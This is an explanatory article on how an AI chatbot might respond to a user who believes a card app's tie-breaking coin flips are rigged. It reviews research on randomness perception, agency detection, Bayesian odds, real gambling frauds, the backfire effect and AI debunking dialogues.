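# Can an AI Correct a Belief in Hidden Manipulation by Asking for Predictions?

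## What is the mistake, and what would a prediction test look like?

People who lose repeatedly at games of chance often come to suspect that somebody is controlling the outcomes. Some now tell this to a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). The chatbot can contradict the suspicion, ask what it is based on, or propose a prediction test. In this test, the user says beforehand what the suspicion implies will happen, both sides agree how to score it, and then they record the outcomes. There is no known trial of an AI proposing such a test. The case for it therefore rests on related research, mostly by psychologists who study randomness, corrections and changes of belief, and more recently on studies of persuasion by LLMs.

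Suppose a card-game app settles ties by a coin flip. One user is sure the app makes them lose, and estimates that they win only 30% of the flips. They haven't kept count, so the estimate comes from memory, and they best remember an evening when they lost five flips in a row. They ask an AI whether the app is cheating. The AI can't see the app's code or any log of past flips.

Real players make similar complaints. On the forum LessWrong, *aarongertler's shortform* describes a thread, apparently with thousands of contributors, about the shuffling in Magic: The Gathering Arena, a digital card game. One player was ready to bet that any player's winning percentage was "30% or less". aarongertler adds that nobody ever seems to think the shuffler is rigged in their favour. In *Rigged Matchmaking Concerns*, a post on the publisher's feedback site, a player writes that bad streaks are rare with physical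 cards but "feel algorithmically enforced" in the app.

Agency detection is the ability to notice agents and their actions in one's surroundings. If the app's flips are fair, the user has made an agency-detection error by attributing an outcome to a deliberate agent when no agent caused it. Calling the user's belief a "suspicion" does not imply that it is right or wrong, and the AI usually cannot tell which it is at the start of the conversation.

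An older theory is that such errors come from an evolved, "hyperactive" detector for agents, because fleeing from a rustle in the grass does little harm and ignoring a predator can do a lot. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, reviewed almost thirty years of research on this idea and found no good evidence for it. If anything, people facing ambiguous cues tend to assume that no agent is there. Willard and Russell-Wilks propose instead that people infer a mind when something important happens to them and they lack a better explanation. Their subject is belief in gods and spirits, so applying the proposal to card games is an extrapolation, but it fits the example well. The user hasn't glimpsed anybody and is trying to explain a run of losses, which "the app is doing it" does.

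### Why fair flips look rigged

Fair coins produce more streaks than people expect. Twenty flips can fall in 1,048,576 equally likely orders, and 786,568 contain no run of five or more losses, so about 25% contain at least one. (Sequences without such a run end in at most four losses after the last win, so the count for each length is the sum of the counts for the five lengths before it.) About a quarter of users of a fair app will therefore see such a streak in their first twenty ties. Someone who plays ten sessions of twenty ties has a 94% chance of seeing one in at least one session.

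Most people underestimate how often this happens by chance. A fair coin switches from one outcome to the other half of the time on average. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, asked 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester how likely a fair coin was to have produced each of ten sequences, and they typically rated the one that switched 60% of the time as most likely. That small difference has a large effect on streaks. If a coin switched 60% of the time, the chance that the next four flips would all repeat the present one would be 2.6%, compared with 6.3% for a fair coin. Someone who expects that much switching will find an ordinary losing streak of this length more than twice as surprising as it should be.

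This result has held up. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* reviews earlier work and reports that people see sequences that switch less than about 60% of the time as too streaky, and conclude that the process behind them is not random. The newest data come from *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents designed and ran the experiments. The 359 participants chose the more random-looking of two sequences in 23,104 trials, and they leaned towards sequences with more switching than chance produces (0.66, where 0.50 would mean no preference).

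The gambler's fallacy, a closely related misperception, is the belief that a run of heads from a fair coin makes tails more likely on the next flip. After five losses, a user who thinks this way feels that a win is due and sees a sixth loss as interference. Few people endorse the fallacy when asked outright. Among Farmer and colleagues' participants, 80% said they would bet on tails after five heads, but three quarters of those also said that heads and tails were equally likely. Of all participants, 87% admitted that equal odds felt wrong.

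Farmer and colleagues think the feeling comes from experience, because people see random events in short stretches, which are misleading. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* reports that four heads in a row turn up somewhere in only about 47% of twenty-flip sequences. Three heads followed by a tail turn up in about 75%. The two patterns are equally frequent on average, but runs overlap (five heads contain two runs of four), so they bunch together in some sequences and are missing from others. A person who has watched only a few short sequences may well have seen hardly any runs of four.

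If so, more experience should help, and in the experiment it did. Everyone watched the same 200 random flips, one at a time. Participants who saw them in blocks of 10 or 100 then moved closer to the true 50% switching rate, both in the sequences they made up and in the ones they judged most random. Those who saw them in blocks of five did not shift significantly. This is encouraging for any method that has a user watch real outcomes. A major limitation is that the experimenters had told participants the sequence was random, which a user who suspects the app does not accept.

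iPod owners had the same misperception. *Why Randomness Doesn't Feel Random*, by the mathematician Kit Yates in Behavioral Scientist, recounts their complaints that the shuffle function kept playing songs by the same artist together, even though the order was random. Apple eventually changed the function so that the next song could not be too similar to the last, and Steve Jobs joked that the company was making it less random so that it would feel more random. After that change, a listener who suspected that something was steering the order would have been correct.

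### Three ways to reply

The AI could contradict the user: "The flips are random. You have a 50% chance each time, and losing streaks are normal." This reply assumes that the user lacks a fact and will drop the belief once a trusted source supplies it. The betting answers above suggest that many users already know the fact. Willard and Russell-Wilks retell a similar case from anthropology. When a granary collapsed on some people among the Azande of central Africa, the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard explained that termites had eaten through it. The Azande knew about the termites. They wanted to know why it fell at that moment on those people, and their answer was witchcraft. A more basic problem with contradicting the user is that an AI without access to the code does not know that the flips are random.

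The AI could ask about the user's reasons, with questions such as "How did you arrive at 30%?" and "Would you have noticed an evening when you won more than usual?" This is a form of Socratic questioning, in which a person examines their reasons for a belief without being told it is wrong. It assumes that the user holds the belief for reasons they can recall, and that they will see which ones are weak once they examine them. The AI doesn't have to make any claim about the app. But the questions add no new evidence, so a user whose memory is skewed can answer them all sincerely and still believe the same thing.

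Or the AI could invite a prediction: "If the app is working against you, how many of the next 40 ties do you expect to win? Let's write that down, agree what result would count against your suspicion, and then keep score." This assumes that the suspicion is an expectation about future flips and that the user would care if it failed. Either assumption can be false. Some people say an app is rigged mainly to express annoyance, and others hold the belief in a form that no particular result would contradict. Where both assumptions hold, the AI can honestly offer the test without knowing how it will turn out, because the flips might support the user's suspicion.

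### Belief as odds

What a set of flips ought to do to a belief is a matter of arithmetic. Odds are the convenient unit. To give odds of 1 to 4 that the app is cheating is to hold that cheating is a quarter as probable as fairness, which makes its probability 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

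The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one explanation than under another. In the example, the user has a 30% chance of winning each flip if there is cheating and a 50% chance if there isn't. A loss has a probability of 0.7 with cheating and 0.5 without it, so each loss multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Each win multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

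Suppose the user starts at odds of 1 to 4 and then loses five new flips in a row. The likelihood ratio is 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4, so the odds become 5.4 to 4, a probability of 57%. An AI that started at 1 to 100 would move to 5.4 to 100, or about 5%. They still disagree, though both have reasoned correctly. Because they agree on the likelihood ratio, they can agree on a scoring rule without first settling who is right. The flips have to be new because the streak that aroused the suspicion stood out from many forgotten evenings, so a ratio of 5.4 would overstate the strength of that evidence.

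According to one account of agency detection, prior odds affect what people perceive as well as what they conclude. *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection* (Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen, 2024) summarises this account. The brain combines its prior expectation of meeting an agent with how well an agent would explain the incoming signals, and when the signals are poor, the expectation dominates. In an earlier experiment, people led to expect many beings in an empty virtual environment reported more of them than people who expected few. Szymanek and colleagues kept the expected number constant and varied only whether the expected beings were hostile or neutral. Their 199 participants explored an empty, foggy virtual forest and showed no sign that expecting danger raised false detections. By analogy, a user who already thinks that most apps cheat will need very little evidence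 to perceive this one as cheating.

A vague suspicion is also hard to dispel for a mathematical reason. *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?* (Williams and Griffiths, 2013) compared a fair coin with a coin that might have any bias. Ten heads in ten flips favour the biased coin by a factor of more than 90, but five heads and five tails favour the fair coin by a factor of only about 2.7, since a slightly biased coin would produce that split nearly as often. Fair outcomes are therefore weak evidence against "it's biased somehow". They can be much stronger evidence against a specific claim, which is the main reason for asking the user to name a number. For example, 20 wins in 40 flips favour fairness by about 5 to 1 over an unspecified bias, but by about 33 to 1 over a win rate of 30%.

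People seem able to use such evidence when they get it. Williams and Griffiths had 120 undergraduates judge sequences of 40 coin flips. The students found it harder to tell a fair coin from a biased one than to tell a coin that favoured heads from one that favoured tails, but the difference disappeared once the researchers chose sequences that gave equally strong evidence in both tasks. Much of the difficulty therefore came from weak evidence. Unlike a user who feels cheated, however, the students had no money or pride at stake.

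### Private suspicions and public conspiracy theories

Most experiments on correcting beliefs in hidden control deal with conspiracy theories. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* gives the standard definition of a conspiracy theory as an attempt to explain "significant social and political events" by the secret plots of two or more powerful actors. The coin-flip user is worried instead about what is being done to them. That suspicion is closer to what psychologists call paranoia, which *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust* describes as unfounded belief in intentional harm to the self from others. The term covers a wide range, most of it far from illness.

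Alsuhibani, Shevlin and colleagues (2022), in *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid*, tested whether paranoia and conspiracy belief are separate. In three British samples, of 496, 1,519 and 638 people, a model with two distinct but correlated kinds of belief fitted the answers better than a model with one. Paranoid beliefs went with low self-esteem. Conspiracy beliefs, but not paranoid beliefs, went with poor scores on a test of analytical thinking in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The two kinds of belief do have some common ground. Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, in *Someone is pulling the strings*, link conspiracy belief to a general tendency to see intention where it is unlikely to exist. Still, a method that works on conspiracy theories by prompting people to think harder may do less for someone who feels singled out.

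The card app case falls between the two. "The company rigs flips against everyone who stops paying" is a public claim about a powerful actor, and thousands of players may share it. The same user can switch between that claim and a private one, "It makes me lose," within a sentence.

In a debunking dialogue, an AI argues against a belief with facts fitted to the person's own reasons, so it needs access to relevant facts. Many facts about the moon landings are in print, but the only evidence about this user's ties last Tuesday is usually the user's recollection. The AI can get better evidence only by having the user collect it. If an app published its flip logs or let outsiders audit its random number generator, the AI could start with that evidence instead.

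## Why do people see a hidden hand in bad luck, and when are they right?

Misjudging streaks explains only part of the suspicion. A fair coin produces five wins in a row as often as five losses, so players who find streaks suspicious should be just as wary of winning ones, but they hardly ever are. In *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009), the psychologist Carey Morewedge tested whether people look for an agent because the outcome is bad.

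Morewedge's first experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Participants judged whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they said "human" more often after unusually stingy offers than after unusually generous ones. That judgment could be sensible, since a human who keeps the money has a reason to be stingy and a computer doesn't. Morewedge therefore repeated the experiment with human partners who had no financial stake in the game, and he found the same result.

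Two further experiments are closer to the card app. Participants won and lost gambles that another, impartial participant might have influenced. Wins and losses were explicitly equally likely, yet participants were more inclined to see the other person's influence in the losses. Surprise doesn't explain this either, since the difference appeared whether people had expected to win or to lose, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*. Morewedge's explanation is that people would rather attribute an event to someone's intention than to pure chance, and would rather blame somebody else than themselves, but the experiments are stronger evidence for the difference than for this explanation.

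The asymmetry may start in infancy. Hamlin and Baron (2014), in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, found that six-month-olds treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Babies that young are unlikely to be protecting their pride, so the finding is weak evidence against the second half of Morewedge's explanation.

A company that sells advantages to losing players gains from their losses, so the card app's user has a reason for suspicion that Morewedge's participants lacked. The person who might have influenced their gambles gained nothing from anyone's losses.

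### Who flips the coin

People also care who carries out a random procedure, even when it makes no difference to the odds. In *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips*, Furrer, Wilson and Gilbert (2025) ran 11 studies with 5,925 participants. Nearly all the studies varied whether the participant or an opponent called and flipped the coin. People who lost found the process less fair when the opponent had flipped, and they also liked the opponent less.

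The study's supplement, *An Illusion of Unfairness About Random Outcomes*, describes the first experiment. Each student sat with a confederate, a member of the research team posing as another student. A coin flip would supposedly decide which of them got a snack for every correct answer in a learning task and which had to hold a hand in ice water for 30 seconds after every wrong one. The student always lost, because the experimenter supplied a coin with the same face on both sides. On a nine-point scale, students rated the flip's fairness at 6.39 on average when they had flipped the coin themselves, 5.98 when the experimenter had, and 5.63 when the confederate had.

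The experimenter really was a hidden hand, but few students suspected anything. Those whose opponent had flipped had a vague sense that something was unfair, and they were right, but they held the wrong person more responsible. They rated the opponent's responsibility at 2.27 on a five-point scale and the experimenter's at only 1.75.

Across the nine studies that compared losers in this way, with about 4,000 participants, losers rated the process less fair when their opponent had flipped the coin. The effect was small, at 0.31 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random loser whose opponent had flipped would give a lower rating than a random loser from the other group about 59% of the time. Winners thought the process less fair, and felt guiltier, when they had flipped the coin themselves. Both losers and winners seem to have treated flipping as an advantage.

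The feeling doesn't depend on having lost. *Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair* (Young, 2025) reports that even before participants knew the result, they thought the toss was less fair when the other person flipped the coin. In the card app, the software performs every flip, so the user already has that feeling before the first tie.

Furrer and his co-authors also tried to correct the illusion. Telling participants that chance had decided who would flip made no difference. In another study, some participants signed a form acknowledging that the flip was random and that it didn't matter who made it. They rated the process as equally fair whoever flipped, but still felt less responsible and less pleased when the opponent did. According to the supplement, they may have "begrudgingly admitted" fairness. If an AI gets a user to agree that flips are random, the user may be making the same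 kind of grudging admission.

Deliberation did somewhat better. In the last study, all participants had lost a flip made by their opponent, and those who had to give a "logical, reasoned response" rated the flip as fairer and were less angry than those who gave their gut reaction. But an instruction to be logical hints at the answer the researchers want. And because no one had flipped for themselves, the study couldn't show whether deliberation closed the gap between losing your own flip and losing an opponent's. *An Illusion of Unfairness about Random Outcomes*, Furrer's 2022 doctoral dissertation, reports that counterfactual reasoning (thinking through how things could have gone otherwise) weakened the illusion further. Thinking seems to reduce the feeling without removing it, and the 2025 article still calls the illusion "not easily corrected".

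### When blaming an agent is good reasoning

Sometimes an agent really is interfering, and a person who ignores it will misread the evidence. In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) gave 80 people, and then 255, a task in which blaming an agent could be correct.

Participants imagined mining for gold in the Wild West. On each turn they chose one of two mines and got either gold or worthless rocks, and they had to learn from the results which mine was better. In some territories a bandit occasionally replaced gold with rocks, and in others a tycoon occasionally added gold. Participants knew which territory they were in but never saw the bandit or tycoon act.

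In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, 2021), participants knew that the agent intervened on 30% of turns. On the other turns, the better mine paid out 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. After each result, participants said whether they thought the agent had caused it.

Suppose a participant digs in the better mine in the bandit's territory and finds rocks. The bandit is responsible for rocks on 30% of all turns. On the other 70% the mine itself gives rocks 30% of the time, which adds another 21%. The probability that the bandit caused this loss is therefore:

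0.30 / (0.30 + 0.21) = 0.59

Blaming the bandit is the better guess. If the participant had chosen the worse mine, which often gives rocks even without the bandit, the probability that the bandit was responsible would be only 38%. If the participant finds gold, that probability is zero, because the bandit never leaves gold. How much blame is reasonable depends on what the agent can do and how likely the loss was anyway.

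The answer also affects what a person should learn about the mine. In the researchers' model, people revise their estimate of a mine after each turn as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate) × probability that the mine caused the outcome

Suppose someone's estimate is 0.70, their learning rate is 0.1, and they get rocks, which count as 0. Without a bandit, the estimate falls to 0.63. If there is a 59% chance that a bandit caused the outcome, it falls only to about 0.67.

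Participants behaved much like this, learning less from losses where a bandit was around and less from gains where a tycoon was. According to the summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, this happened whether or not they knew how often the agent intervened. In the later version, which 31 people did in a brain scanner, the best-fitting model used each person's own average rate of blaming the agent as its starting belief, instead of the true 30%. So even when a person reasons well, an error in their starting belief will carry through to the conclusion.

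In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020) gave a similar task to 90 people aged 7 to 25. At every age, participants blamed losses mostly on a robber and rarely on a generous millionaire, which matched what each could do. But across all the hidden agents, they attributed more outcomes to an agent when they found rocks. People evidently can show Morewedge's asymmetry and still reason fairly sensibly about agents.

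Blaming a bandit for losses was reasonable in the mines because the bandit was known to exist, but the user of the card app doesn't know that there is a hidden manipulator. If a territory had only a 1% chance of having a bandit, the probability that a bandit caused a given loss in the better mine would drop from 59% to about 1%, even though the loss is the same. The user's conviction may therefore come less from faulty reasoning about flips than from assuming that a manipulator exists.

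Taking a hidden hand for granted has a drawback beyond the ties. If players learn about their own play the way participants learned about the mines, someone who blames the app for lost games will learn little from the mistakes that actually caused the losses.

### Are some people more prone to it?

If some people see agents and patterns everywhere, an AI might too readily judge a suspicion by the kind of person who holds it. The evidence for such a disposition comes mainly from research on conspiracy theories. Douglas and colleagues linked conspiracy belief to a tendency to attribute intentions to inanimate objects. This tendency accounted for the link between lower education and conspiracy belief in a sample of 202 people, and the result held in a second sample of 330 when the researchers controlled for paranormal beliefs.

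In *Connecting the dots* (2017), Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio showed 264 American adults ten random sequences of ten coin tosses and asked how random or "determined" each one looked. People who rated the sequences as more determined also tended to believe more in well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37) and in invented ones about the drink Red Bull (0.44). Differences in the ratings account for about 14% of the differences in belief in the well-known theories and 19% of those in belief in the invented ones.

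Other studies found a weaker link or none. Hart and Graether, in *Something's Going on Here* (2018), measured agency detection by showing people animated triangles and asking how purposeful their movements were. These ratings had a correlation of 0.10 with conspiracy belief in a sample of 422 people. In a second sample of 831, the correlation was 0.06 and not statistically significant. It disappeared in both samples when the analysis included other traits. Suspicious and eccentric thinking, and the belief that the world is dangerous, predicted conspiracy belief much better. Hart and Graether caution that their triangle test was crude and may have hidden a stronger relationship.

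Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015) also asked whether conspiracy believers are less inclined to see randomness, and found no relationship. Van Prooijen and colleagues reply that some of the sequences in that study were very unlikely to be random, such as twelve identical outcomes in a row, so its score mixed seeing false patterns with spotting real ones. Also, many participants were students, among whom such links tend to be weaker. These objections are reasonable, but nobody has shown that they explain the difference.

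Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Seeing patterns might lead to suspicion, suspicion might lead people to see patterns, or a third trait might produce both. Van Prooijen and colleagues tested the first possibility directly by telling some participants to search coin-toss sequences intuitively for patterns and telling others that the sequences were random, with a 50% chance on each toss. The searchers saw more patterns but did not believe more in conspiracy theories. Searching was indirectly linked to belief, statistically, through seeing patterns, but the researchers accept that this can't establish causation without a direct effect. Participants who had just been told the sequences were random still rated them 3.32 on average, on a seven-point scale where 1 meant totally random.

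The evidence that suspicion makes people see patterns is slightly better. In the last experiment in the series, participants read an article that either supported or dismissed conspiracy theories about the American government. Those who read the supportive article then saw somewhat more connections between world events (4.73 against 4.36 out of 7) and believed somewhat more in unrelated conspiracy theories.

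Even a strong link would be of limited use to an AI deciding how to respond. It would help predict who complains about an app, but not whether the complaint is correct, because the app's code is the same whoever complains.

### When the players were right

Some suspicious players have been right. The South Korean company Nexon sold "cubes" in its online role-playing game MapleStory, paid items that randomly rerolled the bonuses on a player's equipment. In January 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon about 11.6 billion won for secretly changing the odds. From 2010 the company had made popular bonuses less likely, and from 2011 to 2021 it had made some of the most desirable combinations impossible. It had also lowered the chance that one type of cube would raise an item to the top grade, from 1.8% to 1%.

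A single player could hardly have noticed that last change. They would need about 2,100 cubes, on average, to gather evidence favouring 1% over 1.8% by 100 to 1. The affair became public through documents instead. In February 2021 an update notice announced that certain bonuses would now appear with equal probability, and players inferred that the probabilities had been unequal before. They protested, and Nexon published its odds, which showed that some combinations could never appear. The regulator then investigated and uncovered the history of the changes.

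In 2007, online poker players found fraud in outcome data. That September, an account called POTRIPPER won a tournament on the site Absolute Poker with play that looked impossibly good. The runner-up asked the company for a record of the hands and received a file that also contained the other players' hidden cards. Members of a poker forum studied the file and saw that POTRIPPER had played as if those cards were visible. They also found that an account that had been watching the table traced back to the company. Absolute Poker admitted in October that someone had exploited its system.

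At its sister site UltimateBet, players pooled their logs of hands and found an account winning far more than luck could explain. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed both sites from a Mohawk territory near Montreal, later held the former poker champion Russ Hamilton mainly responsible, and UltimateBet refunded players about $22 million. On both sites, the cheats could see their opponents' cards but did not rig the shuffle, so a player who tested whether the deal was random would have found nothing wrong.

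An unclaimed ticket and security footage exposed the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States, and outcome data played no part. Someone bought the winning ticket for a multimillion-dollar jackpot in Iowa in December 2010. Nobody came forward for almost a year, and then a lawyer tried to claim the prize for a trust in Belize. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released security footage of the purchase, and acquaintances recognised Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran the draw. Investigators later found that he had written code that let him predict the winning numbers on three dates a year. He pleaded guilty in 2017. The results gave ordinary ticket holders no sign of the fraud, because the numbers looked random and the draws on other dates were sound.

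### What an AI should assume at the start

These cases rule out a prior probability of zero, under which no evidence could ever change the AI's mind. But they don't show what the prior should be, because they leave out the frauds that nobody caught and the many fair games that never make the news. Nobody has counted how many games are secretly rigged, so the AI has to judge the probability from the circumstances.

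Money is the most useful clue. In every case above, somebody stood to profit and had the access needed to manipulate the outcome. The prior probability of manipulation should therefore be higher for the odds on a paid item than for a coin flip that settles ties with no money at stake. It should go up if the card app pays out prizes or sells something to players who keep losing. It should go down if an independent body checks the flips, though how far depends on the checker's access to the code.

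The complaint itself should change the AI's beliefs very little. In the running example, an app that let the user win 30% of flips would produce a run of five losses within the first twenty flips about 73% of the time, compared with about 25% for a fair app. A new user's report of such a streak therefore roughly triples the odds of cheating, from 1:100 to about 3:100. A user who has played ten twenty-flip sessions would very probably have seen one on either kind of app, so the same report from that user is almost no evidence of cheating. The user's certainty adds little evidence, because losses prompt people to look for culprits anyway.

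The exact prior matters fairly little, because more flips can make up for one that is too low. If the app really gave the user a 30% chance, about 56 new flips would bring an AI from odds of 1 to 100 to even odds, on average. Starting from 1 to 1,000 would take about 84, so a prior that is too low by a factor of ten would add about 28 flips.

The kind of cheating the AI has in mind matters more. It can learn something about a 30% win rate from forty recorded ties, but they would not reveal an opponent who sees the user's cards or a paid item whose best prize never appears. For those, the AI would do better to suggest looking for published odds, pooled records from other players or a regulator's findings.

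## Does telling people they are wrong backfire?

Contradicting the card player might strengthen the player's suspicion. Psychologists call it a backfire effect when a correction leaves people believing a false claim more strongly than before. Writers who favour gentler methods often cite this effect. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), for example, warns that supplying information "can sometimes paradoxically backfire" and recommends a more Socratic approach. If corrections usually backfired, an AI would have a strong reason to propose a prediction test before disagreeing.

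### How the evidence for backfire weakened

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the idea that corrections can backfire famous with *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush implied that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some students read a version that also reported the Duelfer Report's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles. About a third of the conservatives who read the uncorrected article agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with about two thirds of those who read the correction.

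The wording of the question may have contributed to the backfire. Students rated a statement that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative could accept everything in the report and still agree, since well-hidden weapons would not be found. In Nyhan and Reifler's second Iraq experiment, a few months later, the correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole. A correction about the effect of Bush's tax cuts on government revenue did backfire among conservatives, but a correction of a liberal misperception about stem cell research did not backfire among liberals.

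Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants on 52 issues, including polarised ones where a backfire seemed most likely. Participants read misleading claims by politicians, and a random selection also read corrections. No correction backfired. Even if corrections had no effect, 52 tests would produce about one statistically significant backfire by chance, so an isolated backfire in an earlier study is not much evidence that the effect is real.

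Unreliable measurement can also make a correction appear to backfire, as Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer explained in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020). Many studies measured a belief with a single question, and people rarely answer the same question identically twice. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by 5 points out of 100, but each rating also varies at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 36% of people will then give a higher rating after the correction than before it. If the standard deviation is only 3 points, about 12% will. People whose first rating happened to be unusually low are especially likely to give a higher one the second time, and a researcher who looks only at them could mistake this for a backfire. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* therefore recommends more reliable measures and a control group that answers twice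 without seeing a correction.

Nyhan reassessed his own finding in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). He wrote that later research and media coverage had exaggerated how general the backfire effect was. He concluded that corrections typically make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that the gain often fades, or politicians and media undo it by repeating the false claim.

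Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help. A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Chan and Albarracín covered 245 results from 75 studies and found an average benefit of only 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

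Part of the dispute is about which groups to compare. Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate its truth at 30 out of 100, people who saw it rate it at 60, and people who saw both the claim and a correction rate it at 40. The correction removed 20 of the 30 points the claim added. But the corrected group still rates the claim 10 points higher than people who never saw it, so comparing those two groups makes the correction look like a failure. In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), the meta-analysts defend combining both comparisons, with a statistical adjustment for the overlap between them. Even with their pessimistic figure, any average backfire effect is probably very small, because the bottom of the interval is a harmful effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

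### Other ways a correction can fail

The 10 points that remain in that example illustrate the continued influence effect, in which people go on using a claim after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Many readers could recall the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Readers did this less when they were given another cause, such as arson.

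PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a newer meta-analysis by the researcher Stasielowicz, which also found that rebuttals were more persuasive when they included an alternative explanation. Checking specific dates and numbers in a theory worked better than encouraging general scepticism.

"It was chance" gives the card player only a partial explanation to replace the belief, just as termites did for the Azande whose granary collapsed. A fuller explanation would be that fair flips often produce runs of five, that losses are more memorable than wins, and that the player wasn't counting.

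In *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction*, Song, Chae and Groeling (2026) found in two experiments with nearly 7,000 participants that the improvement from a fact-check is often temporary. But in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), a large volume of balanced facts durably raised Republicans' confidence in American elections, even though earlier fact-based corrections had failed to shift it.

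A correction is unlikely to last for the card player, because even a fair app keeps producing losing streaks that look like new evidence of manipulation.

Resentment is a separate problem, since people can accept a correction and still dislike being corrected, much as Furrer's participants conceded that a coin flip was fair but still minded who had made it. They may also judge the source more harshly. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) found that participants' prior beliefs influenced how reliable they thought an automated fact-checker was after it had corrected them, particularly when the researchers had described it as not very accurate. A user who dislikes an AI's answer about the card app may trust it less with the next question, even if the suspicion doesn't grow.

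### Arguing with an AI

Most of these corrections were short, standard texts. A debunking dialogue can instead address a particular person's reasons. The best-known test is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An LLM condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated. Afterward, they rated the statement again.

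The debunking dialogue reduced the strength of people's belief by about 20% (from 80 to 64, for example), and the effect was still there two months later. The 20% is not the share of people who changed their minds. The dialogue also worked on people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and it slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't been discussed.

In 2026 the journal Science published an expression of concern about the article. According to the journal's news release, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the article differed from those in the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported both problems to the journal and supplied a corrected analysis. They said its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive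 size.

The corrected data, released in September 2026, include 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second after screening. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The summary published with the data still gives a reduction in belief of about 20% that persisted at two months.

Nyhan, who co-discovered the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had independently reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Members of the original team have since found reductions in several new samples, though most were smaller than 20%.

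### What the dialogues need in order to work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out why the dialogues work. Their first experiment randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure.

| Version | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
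| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI still told participants that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. With a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy, for example, it might mention the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported the result as a null effect.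 In the newer analysis, the fall in belief is small but statistically significant. Some of that fall might have happened without any argument, since this experiment had no control group that discussed something else.

For the other versions, the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the standard effect, so telling participants the AI's aim may have weakened the dialogue somewhat. The best estimate is a loss of 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5. Still, the AI clearly didn't need to hide its aim for the dialogue to work, so an AI can openly tell the card player that it doubts the app is cheating.

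The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue and by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant, compared with 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the full dialogue's effect.

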